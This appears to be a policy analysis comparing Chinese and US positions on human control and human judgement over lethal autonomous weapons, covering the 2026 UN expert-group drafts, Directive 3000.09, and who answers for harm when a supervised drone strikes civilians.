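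Norway's reading seems better, and it captures most of what Article 36 wanted without the disputed word "meaningful". Under it, the army could send the drone over an empty desert road and leave it alone, because nothing is likely to happen there that requires a new judgement. Over the market road, the army would have to keep some means of acting on a new judgement.

### What China asked for

China's delegate spoke late that afternoon. The record is a machine transcript of an interpreter's English, so individual words may be wrong, but the requests are fairly clear. The measures in the table come from paragraph 38, which listed ways to put control and judgement into practice.

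| Part of the draft | What it provided | China's request |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 36, first sentence | "Control and human judgement" are needed | Return to "human judgement and control" |
| Sentence on constant control | Present in June, gone in August | Keep it |
| Measure (a) | Use within a responsible chain of command and control, with a human assessing legal obligations and ethical considerations | Accept "responsible" for the sake of consensus, but delete the detail that follows |
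| Measure (b) | Limits on effects through the scale of the operation, types of targets, duration and geographical scope | Keep the types of targets |
| Measure (c) | No substantial change to target or mission parameters unless a human makes or authorises it | Concerns, without new wording |
| Measure (d) | Ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon in a timely manner | Build in deactivation and self-destruction "as needed" during development |

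She first said that human control should be the "core element" of the provision. She added that human judgement was very important but was already part of people's control over weapon systems. The African group held the opposite view, that judgement comes first and informs control. To show flexibility, however, she said China could support a return to the older wording, which she attributed to Africa, Pakistan and Mexico, among others, although Mexico had said that it could live with the new order if Ireland's text came with it. In 2026, China thus proposed a sentence containing "human judgement", one of the two terms it had rejected in 2016.

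On word order, China sided with many of the governments that had wanted meaningful human control, against the United States, Britain and Israel, which preferred the new version. But it was much closer to the sceptics on what people would have to do. It did not take up Ireland's requirement that people keep the capacity to act on their judgement, and most of its amendments to the measures would have loosened them.

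In 2022 China wrote that acceptable weapons are "always under human control", but in 2026 it asked the group to state that control need not be constant, because battlefields and circumstances vary. Both statements can be true if limits set before launch count as control, which is a looser reading of "always". China's delegate didn't put it that way, but the request is the best evidence so far that Chinese officials read the word loosely. That reading brings the phrase much closer to what other military powers were already prepared to accept.

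China's doubts about measure (c) are harder to reconcile with its earlier papers. The measure would stop a weapon from substantially changing its own targets or mission unless a person approved. Italy supported it as a limit on systems that keep learning after activation, which is very close to what China calls "evolution". China nevertheless worried that the measure might lead to constant human control and that it didn't let people authorise changes reliably in advance. This concern has some merit, since a person can't approve a new route for a drone that has lost its link. Türkiye had proposed a solution that morning, according to a United Nations transcript, in which a person would authorise the later use of a modified system instead of each modification. China could have backed that wording and kept its protection against weapons that evolve beyond their instructions.

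On measure (d), China read out its replacement in English: "appropriate deactivation and self-destruction capabilities should be incorporated as needed". The delegate explained that some small weapons already deactivate automatically when they lose contact. This suggests that China would accept a machine that stops itself, a question the 2022 paper left open. But the wording is much weaker than that paper's suspension clause. "At any time" has become "as needed", and the duty falls on developers, who could decide that a particular weapon doesn't need the feature. India and the United States also wanted softer language here, arguing that nobody can always deactivate a weapon in time. China may have accepted the same point. If so, it no longer wanted everyone to make the literal promise it had made in 2022.

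Three days later, the group adopted the report by consensus, according to a United Nations transcript, and the reversed order seems to have survived in it. When in den Bosch presented the report to the Preparatory Committee, he spoke of "control and human judgement", the order the sceptics had wanted.

### Is the vagueness objection sound?

China objected to "meaningful human control" in one clause in 2016 and never set out the objection at length. The objection depends on two premises, that a legal rule needs definite terms and that "human judgement" and "meaningful human control" are indefinite. If both are true, neither term can define the human role.

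There is good evidence for the second premise. Article 36's account and the two philosophers' account lead to different conclusions about a drone that recognises surrender but that nobody can recall. The questions In den Bosch asked in 2025 show that states had not settled the meaning of even the successor phrase. Ukraine said on 1 September that control and judgement remained "not entirely defined". But Roff and Moyes had published their four components eight months before China's paper. The phrase had no agreed meaning in 2016, but its supporters had proposed one that China could have criticised, and China's paper doesn't discuss it.

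The first premise is weaker, because IHL depends on open standards. Commanders must take "feasible" precautions and refrain from attacks that would cause "excessive" civilian harm, and no treaty quantifies either word. The CCW protocol on mines and booby-traps, to which China is a party, defines feasible precautions as those that are practicable in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. The United States reminded the group in September that feasibility is central to the rules on precautions. How thorough an assessment has to be, for example, depends partly on the time available. Courts can also make open terms more specific. Ukraine mentioned the standard of a reasonable military commander, which it traced to the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia.

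China relied on such a standard in the same paper as its objection, which said that LAWS are "incapable of proportionate decisions". Proportionality depends on what is excessive, one of the most open terms in the law, yet China was confident enough of its meaning to conclude that these machines could not apply it.

A defender of China could answer that "feasible" qualifies actions everyone can recognise, such as checking a target or choosing a smaller bomb, whereas "meaningful" qualifies "control", and states disagree about what control is. This distinction is fair. Ukraine thought that leaving terms undefined could be a deliberate strategy, and also warned that certain actors might exploit the gap. A new standard with no practice behind it is easier to abuse than one that armies have applied for decades.

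The objection is also stronger against a definition than against a rule of conduct. If a treaty bans a class of weapons, a government needs to know before it buys a weapon whether it belongs to that class, and "a weapon without meaningful human control" would be a poor description for deciding this. China was writing about definitions in 2016, so it had a point. The expert group in effect agreed, since it characterised LAWS by what they can do. Cuba asked for meaningful human control to be part of that paragraph and gained little support. But most of those who favour the phrase want it as a rule for what commanders must do in an attack, and open terms are normal in such rules.

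The other reply is that "human control" has no agreed definition either, so China's own phrase fails its test that vague terms can't define the human role. China might reasonably answer that its 2022 paper explains the phrase by adding suspension, training and compliance with IHL. But Article 36 can give the same answer, since it explained "meaningful human control" with information, timely action and accountability, so both phrases should be accepted on the strength of their explanations or both rejected.

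China's statements in September 2026 make it hard to believe that vagueness was ever its only objection. It did repeat that complaint, calling "responsible" a subjective judgement. But it also asked the group to remove several of the most concrete items in the draft. Duration and geographical scope are measurable, and China called the list containing them "quite limiting". The ICRC had noted earlier that afternoon that the draft set no maximum time or area, so each state would still have chosen its own figures. China also said that legal obligations were internal affairs on which there could be no uniform standard, an odd position for a government that had once demanded a strict definition.

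These positions can be reconciled. China has wanted a precise definition of LAWS, which would keep other weapons out, and latitude in what people must do with the weapons it covers. Many governments want both. But a vague adjective like "meaningful" would leave China plenty of latitude, so it may instead object to the word because others could use it to question whether China's control is good enough.

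## Comparison with the United States' "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States doesn't accept "meaningful human control" either, but it has had a written standard since 2012. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) required designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced it in January 2023 and kept the phrase. The only change to that sentence was from "shall" to "will", which is probably a matter of house style.

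Neither version defines "appropriate". Human Rights Watch's *Review 2023 US Policy Autonomy Weapons Systems* (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clarify the term, and the Arms Control Association, a Washington group, also noted the omission. China's 2016 complaint that "human judgement" is vague therefore applies to the American phrase about as well as to any other. But the Pentagon attached procedures to its phrase, and these probably restrain weapons more than the phrase does.

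### What the directive requires

Whether a weapon is "autonomous" or "semi-autonomous" depends on who selects the target. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself after activation, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or a specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a given model. The drone over the road is autonomous because it looks for any armoured vehicle, but it would be semi-autonomous if the operator sent it against one column that scouts had found. The expert group made nearly the same distinction in its 2026 characterisation.

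Both kinds of weapon must be tested in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts and tries to fool them. They must complete their attacks within the time and area the commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input". Trained operators must be able to understand the controls easily, see the system's status and follow clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

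Senior officials must also approve autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The first approval comes from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The officials must verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. A weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, intended targets or intended setting change substantially.

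Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review, though not from the testing:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people aboard by intercepting sudden or massed attacks, provided that they fire at objects and not at people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by firing at objects;
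- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as a jammer.

The ship's defensive gun falls under the exemption for crewed platforms. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for weapons that are not exempt.

The directive does not ban any type of weapon, as Michael Horowitz, then one of the Pentagon officials responsible for the policy, told Breaking Defense after the revision. The outlet found no major new limits in the longer text. China has at least proposed a ban, although it may not cover any real weapon.

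### Why "judgment" and not "control"

In a paper on human-machine interaction that it gave the expert group in August 2018, the American delegation explained why it uses "judgment" rather than "control". It argued that control over a weapon differs from judgment over the use of force. An operator might control every aspect of a weapon but exercise hardly any judgment if he presses a button by reflex whenever the software recommends a strike.

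The paper also argued that a person can exercise judgment through automation. Its examples included computerised air and missile defences, which can hit an incoming projectile faster and more accurately than a gunner could by hand. The commander's decision to defend a ship is the same either way. The Americans' main concern was that machines carry out what commanders and operators intend. They defended "appropriate" as a deliberately flexible word, because the right level of human judgment can vary between weapons, battlefields and even the functions of a single weapon.

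Suppose a commander has good evidence that enemy tanks are using the road and that no civilians are on it. She could have a gun crew shell the road, aiming every round, or send the drone, which nobody steers after launch. People control the gun more directly, but a shell may land on a farmhouse 80 metres away while the drone hits a tank. The more automated weapon would then carry out her intention more accurately. The United States made similar claims about automated targeting and self-destructing or self-deactivating munitions in another paper that spring, on the technology's humanitarian benefits.

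This is a good argument against treating control as valuable in itself. It works less well against "meaningful human control", because Article 36 also began its case for that standard with the example of a person who presses a button when a computer prompts him. The argument applies best to a requirement like China's, which calls for human control but doesn't specify what the operator must understand.

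The argument is also weaker for long flights. If a bus stops beside the tank during the flight, the drone may accurately carry out an intention that the commander would no longer have if she knew about the bus. The directive addresses this by limiting time and area, which reduces how much can change. But those limits come from the commander's intentions, and the drone is still within them when the bus arrives.

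Both governments connect the human role with obedience to orders, though the American version covers more. In its 2025 white paper, China said the purpose of control was to prevent "unauthorized actions". The Pentagon wants to minimise "unintended engagements", which include harm to civilians beyond what the law of war and the commander's intent allow. An authorised strike can therefore still be a failure under the directive. However, the Pentagon added that minimising failures means reducing them to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, so it did not promise the lowest possible risk.

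### The two standards side by side

The table compares the directive with China's 2022 working paper, the fullest statement of what China would accept.

| Question | United States, 2023 directive | China, 2022 working paper |
|---|---|---|
| When does a person have to decide? | At a time that suits the weapon and the situation, which can be before launch | Control must last "always", with no particular decision named |
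| Must people be able to stop the weapon? | Only if it counts as operator-supervised; otherwise the weapon may end the attack itself | Yes, "at any time" |
| Who decides what is appropriate? | Designers and commanders, with named senior officials for many autonomous weapons | Each country, through its own measures |
| What legal force does it have? | Binding policy inside the department, open to waiver and revision | None; it is a proposal to other states |

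Judging by the wording alone, China is stricter than the United States about the weapon in flight but less strict about what officials must do before launch.

A homing missile with no abort function can meet the directive's standard because the human judgment happens before launch. An operator picks an enemy warship and fires, and the missile flies to the area where the ship should be before switching on its seeker. The directive classes such "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous if the operator's procedures make it as likely as possible that the seeker will find only the chosen target. No senior review is needed, and nobody has to be able to recall the missile. It must still stay within its limits of time and area, but it can do that mechanically, for instance by destroying itself if it finds nothing before its fuel runs out.

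The weapon fails China's suspension test because people can't stop it once it has left the ship. Good procedures make it less likely that a ferry will sail into the area during the flight, but they don't rule it out. The US standard doesn't require a way to stop the weapon if that happens, whereas China's clause, taken literally, would.

This comparison needs two qualifications. A missile that used AI to recognise ships would be harder to approve in the United States, because the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI call for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The looser wording that China proposed in September 2026, with deactivation built in "as needed", would allow homing missiles.

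The result is reversed for a loitering munition with a working abort link and an operator watching. That weapon would be acceptable under China's 2022 paper if its owner obeys humanitarian law.

The same munition would have to go through the full American process. It counts as autonomous because it selects its own targets from a class, even though an operator supervises it, and the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defence. The army would need signatures from three senior officials before developing it and three more signatures before fielding it. Switching from hunting tanks in open desert to attacking rocket launchers in a city would probably be a substantial enough change to require two new approvals. Under China's wording, the munition would remain acceptable as long as the link worked and the attacks stayed lawful.

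The directive would also give a reviewer some grounds to object to the swarm whose supervisor has ten seconds to veto forty strikes, because the controls are supposed to help operators make "informed and appropriate decisions" about targets. But the swarm's makers could reply that the informed decision came at launch, and the word "appropriate" allows that reply.

This comparison covers published requirements, which may differ from practice in both countries. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the senior review or would have to. Outsiders therefore know what questions the reviewers must ask, but not whether they have ever refused to approve a weapon.

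The evidence about the Pentagon's wider rules on responsible AI is slightly better. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the rules. Four officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the rules, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment. The office responsible for teaching the rules had filled three of its ten posts.

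Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. The rules came from a 2021 memo, not the directive. But the directive also relies on monitoring and on people who know the Pentagon's AI principles, so the findings give reason to doubt that detailed procedures guarantee careful use.

### A policy that Washington is rewriting

The January 2023 text was still current in mid-2026. On 5 June, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war, as the administration now calls the defence secretary, 90 days to update the directive. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have announced a revision by early December, though it could have issued one without publicity.

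The memorandum also requires an annual review. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that this puts the policy on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The meaning of "appropriate" could therefore change every year even if the word stays in the policy.

Trump's instructions suggest the direction of the new directive. He wanted faster adoption of AI and complained that earlier administrations had "imposed undue bureaucracy". The directive is supposed to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". In the memorandum, Trump also accused unnamed competitors of using autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight.

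Some of the memorandum's vocabulary is close to China's. It requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", while Chinese officials ask for AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable". The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed", but the Chinese texts don't define the term. A weapon could be controllable in either the American or the Chinese sense without anyone watching a particular strike.

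Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected to the deadline. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the danger if a rewrite shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that he was worried about unintended harm to Americans and allies. He treated the existing directive as a serious safeguard, a more favourable view than campaigners took in 2023.

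Congress could make the standard harder to change by writing it into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into its draft of the annual defence bill. The draft would also make the senior review law and require these weapons to allow human supervision, include some means of intervention or termination, and record how they selected targets.

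The requirement for a means of termination would bring the American standard much closer to China's suspension clause, and might raise a question the directive avoids about the homing missile. But the committee also wanted the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon. Negotiators still had to produce a final text, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*. Until they do, the standard remains a policy that a president can order the Pentagon to rewrite in three months.

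### Two objections to "meaningful human control"

China's published objection to "meaningful human control" is that the phrase is too vague to define anything. American diplomats have also complained that governments interpret it differently, but they object mainly to the word "control". They think a rule about control directs attention to how much the operator controls the machine, when it should concern whether the attack does what a responsible commander intended. A precise definition would resolve China's complaint but not the main American one, and the Americans might find it worse than a vague one because it would be harder to reconcile with missile defences and weapons with no radio link.

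In practice, each government would let the state that uses a weapon decide whether it has met the standard. China asks countries to take their own measures, and in Geneva it described legal obligations as internal affairs. The United States holds that existing law suffices and lets its own officials decide what "appropriate" means. If either country lost contact with a drone it had sent over a market road, it could say that it had met its own standard, and neither standard gives outsiders a right to check.

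There are reasons for this secrecy besides a wish to avoid scrutiny. Only the state that owns a weapon has the test data, and it would be foolish to publish how the weapon recognises a decoy. But the United States has published the questions its reviewers ask without revealing any answers, and China could do the same with little loss of military advantage.

The directive's main gap is software that recommends targets. The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it may not cover a model that gives an officer a list of buildings to bomb. CSIS argues for changing the definition of a weapon system to include the whole chain from detection to strike. Chinese officials have sometimes used broader language than the directive. In May 2026, Meng Xiangqing called for people to keep control of decisions and of war itself, but he did not explain how an army would apply this to software that recommends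 targets.

### The nuclear statement of November 2024

The two governments have agreed on the words "human control" once, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the American account, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", a much narrower subject than autonomous weapons. They also stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

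The Americans could accept the word "control" here because it applied to a decision. Nobody can call back a ballistic missile after launch, so a nuclear weapon would fail a suspension test, just as the homing missile does. The leaders' statement requires only that people decide whether to launch, which is close to what the Pentagon means by "judgment."

The promise was also easy to make because very few people in either country take part in a decision to use nuclear weapons, and neither leader would want to give that decision to a computer. With conventional weapons, junior officers make thousands of decisions, often in seconds and with poor communications, and a military may gain a good deal by automating some of them.

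Even the nuclear promise has no means of verification, and it doesn't cover AI that processes early warnings or suggests targets, though either could shape what a president believes in the ten minutes he has to decide. The Senate committee's draft is similarly limited. Liang notes that it would forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but omits another senator's proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting.

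The statement shows that the two governments can agree on a sentence about human control when they don't have to define human control for a weapon. It is therefore poor evidence that they could agree on a sentence about human control of drones.

### "Human primacy" and the Pentagon

By March 2026 Chinese officials were using the language of human control to criticise the United States. Liang recounts that on 9 January Hegseth told the Pentagon to require its suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic, an American AI company, refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

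On 11 March a reporter asked Jiang Bin, the Chinese defence ministry's spokesman, about the Pentagon's demand and about reports that American forces had used AI extensively in operations against Venezuela and Iran. According to Xinhua's English report, he answered that "human primacy must be upheld" and that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control. He criticised the unrestricted military use of AI and its use to violate other countries' sovereignty. He also warned against letting AI "excessively affect war decisions" and against giving algorithms the power to determine life and death.

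The headline of the ministry's Chinese version, which lacks the clause about weapon systems, uses both 由人主导 ("led by people") and 防止失控 ("prevent loss of control"). The Chinese therefore mentions control as something people might lose, not as a duty towards each weapon. A person can lead an operation by setting its aims and deciding when to attack, without being able to recall a drone. On this reading, Jiang's Chinese is closer than his English to the American idea of judgment, though he was hardly trying to endorse that idea.

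An American official would probably object to the word "unrestricted", because the law of war still applies under "any lawful use" and the directive was also in force in March. The dispute with Anthropic was partly about whether a company or the government should set the limits. That reply is fair as long as the government's own limits stay strict, but Trump ordered the directive rewritten less than three months later.

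The spokesman's answer is weak evidence of what China would require of its own army. He was criticising a rival, and his word "excessively" allows AI some influence on decisions in war. His remark about life and death had no such qualifier. Taken literally, it would rule out a loitering munition that chooses its own tank and kills the crew, even if an operator were watching and could abort the attack. That weapon would be acceptable under China's 2022 paper.

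## Who answers for harm in China's account

A loitering munition meets China's 2022 conditions for human control if an operator watches it and can abort its attack. If the munition still kills a family, someone may have to answer for the deaths, but that person isn't necessarily the operator. Chinese officials usually discuss this using the word "responsibility", which has at least four meanings in the Geneva talks.

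- *Duty to manage*: a government has to look after its weapons properly, for example by training soldiers and testing software.
- *State liability*: a state whose forces break the law owes something for it, such as compensation.
- *Personal liability*: a court can punish a commander, an operator or another individual for a violation.
- *Human responsibility*: people answer for decisions to use weapons, and nobody can pass that burden to a machine.

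A government can accept one kind of responsibility and resist another. If it trains every operator, it has met its duty to manage the weapon, but it may still refuse to compensate a victim's family. The term "human responsibility" rules out blaming the weapon, but it doesn't specify which of the people involved should answer for the harm.

### The Guiding Principles

Two of the expert group's Guiding Principles deal with these questions, and China accepted both. They first appeared as "possible" principles in GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), which lists China among the participants. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the group dropped the word "possible" in 2019 and added an eleventh principle to the original ten. The treaty's parties endorsed the list the same year, according to Digital Watch. Both the group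 and the treaty's parties work by consensus, so China could have blocked either step.

Article 36 (2019) reproduces the wording of principles (b) and (d). Under principle (b), human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons "must be retained since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Principle (d) calls for ensuring accountability for developing, deploying and using new weapons in accordance with applicable international law, including by operating the weapons "within a responsible chain of human command and control".

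Principle (b) does little more than affirm human responsibility. Article 36 saw some use in that, given the debate at the time, and it does stop a government from ending the matter by blaming the software. There is also a legal reason to hold humans responsible. GGE on LAWS (2019) recorded in its summary of the discussions that many delegations thought only humans can comply with IHL, and it makes little sense to say that a machine broke a law it can't obey.

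Principle (d) is more practical because it covers developers as well as users, and an investigator can use a chain of command to identify the people involved. But it creates no new offence or court. The reference to "applicable" law leaves each state with the obligations it already had.

The group also connected responsibility with control in its 2018 report, noting that human responsibility could extend to intervening in a weapon's operation, "to the extent possible or feasible", where the law required it. China's 2022 suspension clause had no such qualifier.

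In September 2026, China complained that the word "responsible" in the draft's paragraph on control was subjective. Its consent to principle (d) also weakens that complaint, because it had accepted the same word, in nearly the same phrase, in both 2018 and 2019. The phrase also has a fairly settled meaning in the law of war, which requires armed forces to have a command responsible for its subordinates' conduct.

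### Responsibility in China's own papers

| Paper | What China wrote | Meaning of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 position paper | LAWS cannot make proportionate decisions | Human responsibility, by implication |
| 2021 position paper | Humans are the "final subject of responsibility"; countries need an accountability mechanism and trained operators | Human responsibility and duty to manage; perhaps personal liability |
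| July 2022 working paper on weapons | Countries have a responsibility to manage the risks of AI; developers and users need training and must obey the law | Duty to manage, with legal duties for individuals |
| November 2022 paper on AI ethics | Governments should set up accountability mechanisms, clarify responsibilities and provide for compensation | Duty to manage; liability for AI products and services |
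| November 2025 working paper | Countries should strengthen "national responsibilities" | Duty to manage |

The 2021 paper names humans as ultimately responsible. China asked countries to adhere to that principle, to "establish accountability mechanism for AI" and to give operators the necessary training. All three requests are in one sentence of the paragraph on research and development, next to a call for self-restraint in research, so China's clearest statement on who answers for harm is part of its advice on running a weapons programme. China didn't specify whether the accountability mechanism should be, for example, a military court, an inspector or a procedure for reporting faults.

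In another paragraph, China asked countries to prevent "misuse and malicious use" of weapons and the indiscriminate effects of such behaviour. This wording implies that harm starts with a person who behaves badly. It is much less useful when a weapon hits the wrong vehicle even though everyone followed the manual.

The working paper of July 2022 has more about individuals and less about accountability, a word it doesn't contain. China wrote that those who develop and use acceptable weapons must be trained and must "observe ethics and relevant laws". The training requirement was new for developers, since in 2021 China had asked for it only for operators. But the paper has no rule about what happens to someone who breaks those laws. China used the word "responsibility" only for the duty of all countries to manage the security, legal, ethical and humanitarian risks of AI.

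According to Xinhua's (2022) summary of China's November 2022 ethics paper, governments should clarify the responsibilities of organisations that work with AI, and prepare emergency mechanisms and compensation measures. China submitted the paper to a CCW meeting, but the passage on compensation is about AI products and services, so it would fit harm from a faulty medical program better than harm from a drone strike.

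By November 2025 only the duty to manage was left, in the paragraph where China called for stronger national responsibilities.

In its three weapons papers from 2021 to 2025, China didn't discuss what a state owes after an unlawful strike. Omitting this doesn't amount to denying responsibility. China is a party to Additional Protocol I, as the Lieber Institute notes. The protocol already makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do and, in some cases, liable for compensation. Chinese officials may have seen no reason to repeat these obligations.

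### The accountability gap

Critics of autonomous weapons worry mainly about personal liability. Human Rights Watch (2019) told delegates that fully autonomous weapons would leave a gap in individual criminal responsibility for war crimes. A commander is liable for a subordinate's crimes if she knew or should have known about them and didn't prevent or punish them. That rule is awkward to apply when the subordinate is a machine.

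1. A court can convict a person of a war crime only if that person had some knowledge of what would happen and some control over it.
2. An autonomous weapon may do something that nobody foresaw and nobody could stop.
3. The weapon itself can't be liable.
4. So a weapon may commit what looks like a war crime and leave nobody liable.

China agrees with the third premise. It is harder to say whether the first two hold for the supervised weapons that China would accept.

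Suppose the drone over the road is in its supervised setting, which gives the operator a picture and fifteen seconds to stop the attack. The drone targets a bank's cash van, which has steel plates like a light armoured car's and is about as large and hot. The operator doesn't stop the attack, and the drone kills both guards.

The designer trained the software, which mistook cash vans for scout cars in three of 200 test pictures. She reported this in an appendix. She knew the error rate but nothing about this road, and by Thursday she had no control over the drone. If she had hidden these errors to win the contract, her employer could sack her and a prosecutor might charge her with fraud. A war crime would still be hard to prove, because she didn't intend anyone to attack civilians.

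The reviewer is a lawyer who examined the drone before the army bought it. He read a summary without the appendix and approved the drone for roads with little civilian traffic. He may have done his job badly, but he had even less control than the designer, and he did not know about the three pictures or the van.

The commander chose the road, and her staff's traffic log records the bank's van passing every Thursday. Nobody told her that the drone confuses such vans with military vehicles. The rule about subordinates probably doesn't apply to her, because a drone can't commit a crime and the operator may not have committed one either. She could be liable for her own decision to attack if she ignored obvious precautions. But carelessness is often not enough for a criminal conviction, and the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) normally requires intent and knowledge.

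That leaves the operator, who had a stop button and fifteen seconds to use it. If he read the bank's name on the side of the van and did nothing, he is liable and there is no gap in responsibility. But if the picture was blurred and he was watching five other drones, he had control without the knowledge he needed to use it. People also tend to trust a machine's recommendation, particularly after it has been right forty times in a row. The army might still blame him, since he is the easiest of the four to connect with the strike. When a supervised weapon causes harm, the army can therefore end up punishing the wrong person, or nobody.

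The first premise holds up fairly well for war crimes, but other kinds of responsibility don't depend on it. An army can discipline a careless officer without proving intent. The state can also be liable if its forces failed to take feasible precautions, even when no individual is guilty of a crime. Arguably the army as a whole knew enough to save the guards, because it had both the test results and the traffic log.

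The second premise is weaker in this case than the argument needs. The drone repeated a mistake it had made in testing, and it did so on a road where someone had written down when the van would pass. The four people each had part of the relevant knowledge, but no one had put the parts together. An army can address this, for instance by requiring the commander to read the appendix before she chooses a road, so that someone will have known the risk if another cash van burns.

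Ordinary weapons can leave the same gap, so autonomy didn't create the problem. If a clerk miscopies a map coordinate and a shell hits a farmhouse, there may be no war criminal. But an army that hands more of the choice to software deliberately reduces the number of human decisions a court could examine. The argument is strongest for a drone that has no communications link and runs software that changes in use, because the second premise may be literally true in that case. For supervised weapons, the danger lies mostly in poor records and knowledge split among different people.

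Gerald Mako argued in a Lieber Institute article that it becomes much harder to determine who is accountable when a weapon has substantial but not full autonomy, as China's approach allows. The cash van case supports his argument. Assigning responsibility would be no easier under the American directive, however, because a court couldn't determine from the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" which of the four people to charge.

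### What China's wording would settle

If every state accepted China's wording, the drone's owner could not end the inquiry by blaming a software error. It would also have to show that it had trained the operator and, under the 2022 paper, the designer. If it had not trained them, it would have failed in its duty to manage, regardless of what happened to the individuals.

China's wording wouldn't settle which of the four is liable. "Final" could refer to the last person who could have prevented the strike, which would be the operator, or to the person with the highest authority, which would be the commander. The phrase might also mean humans as opposed to machines, in which case it doesn't identify any particular person. That reading seems the most likely, because China proposed the phrase as a principle for countries to follow in research and development.

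It is equally unclear whether a fifteen-second veto is enough to make an operator liable. The drone met China's 2022 conditions for human control because somebody could have suspended it. A prosecutor could therefore argue that the operator must answer for the strike. China's wording doesn't say what an operator has to know, so it gives him no defence based on the blurred picture, and he would have to rely on ordinary criminal law. The more a state relies on nominal control to show that its weapons are acceptable, the more unfair it is to hold the nominal controller personally liable.

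The guards' families would also not know where to take a claim, because China left accountability mechanisms to each country, as it did its other measures for acceptable weapons.

If the drone were Chinese, an outside court would have limited jurisdiction. China, like the United States, Russia, India and Israel, is not a party to the ICC's statute. The ICC could still try a Chinese commander for a war crime on the territory of a member state. Otherwise it would normally need a referral from the UN Security Council, where China has a veto. In most cases, Chinese authorities would decide whether to prosecute. The Geneva Conventions require them to act against the most serious violations. Mako lists the ICC among the outside bodies that can offer only limited oversight of such weapons.

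### The 2026 passage on responsibility

The drafts by the expert group, the GGE on LAWS, were more specific than China's papers. The December 2025 version of the group's rolling text had a separate five-paragraph part on responsibility and accountability. It named states, parties to a conflict and individuals as remaining responsible, so it covered state and personal liability as well as the principle about machines. It didn't mention compensation.

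Delegations discussed this part in March 2026. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), a statement from that session, welcomed the sentence about machines but argued that real accountability requires meaningful human control. The operator of the cash-van drone illustrates the point, since he had a button but no useful information. The passage got less attention than others that week. Varella (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that the chair's revised text changed only the first three of the draft's five parts.

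Governments went through the passage again on 3 September, the day before the group adopted its report. The record is a machine transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal* (2026). The table compares the December draft with the changes delegations wanted in September.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Requests on 3 September 2026 |
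|---|---|---|
| Who answers | States, parties to a conflict and individuals remain "responsible and accountable" | Russia wanted both responsibility and accountability in each half of the sentence; the United States asked for time |
| Individuals | States must ensure individual accountability, partly through a responsible chain of human command and control | None |
| Practical help | States should provide understandable interfaces, guidance and training | Russia and India preferred "are encouraged to"; Switzerland, Ireland and Sweden wanted to keep "should" |
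| Violations | States must take all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress them | The United States wanted to limit this to a state's own obligations, and Türkiye to its own territory |
| Incidents | States must ensure effective internal mechanisms for investigation, reporting and appropriate action | Russia preferred "are encouraged to"; the United States, Britain and South Korea preferred "need to"; Panama wanted to keep "must" |

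The United States asked for time because the meaning of "accountable" was uncertain. Its delegate said that some governments treat the word as a synonym for "responsible", while others use it for the process of holding violators to account. If the two words are synonyms, the sentence states the same commitment twice. If not, it also commits states to some kind of procedure.

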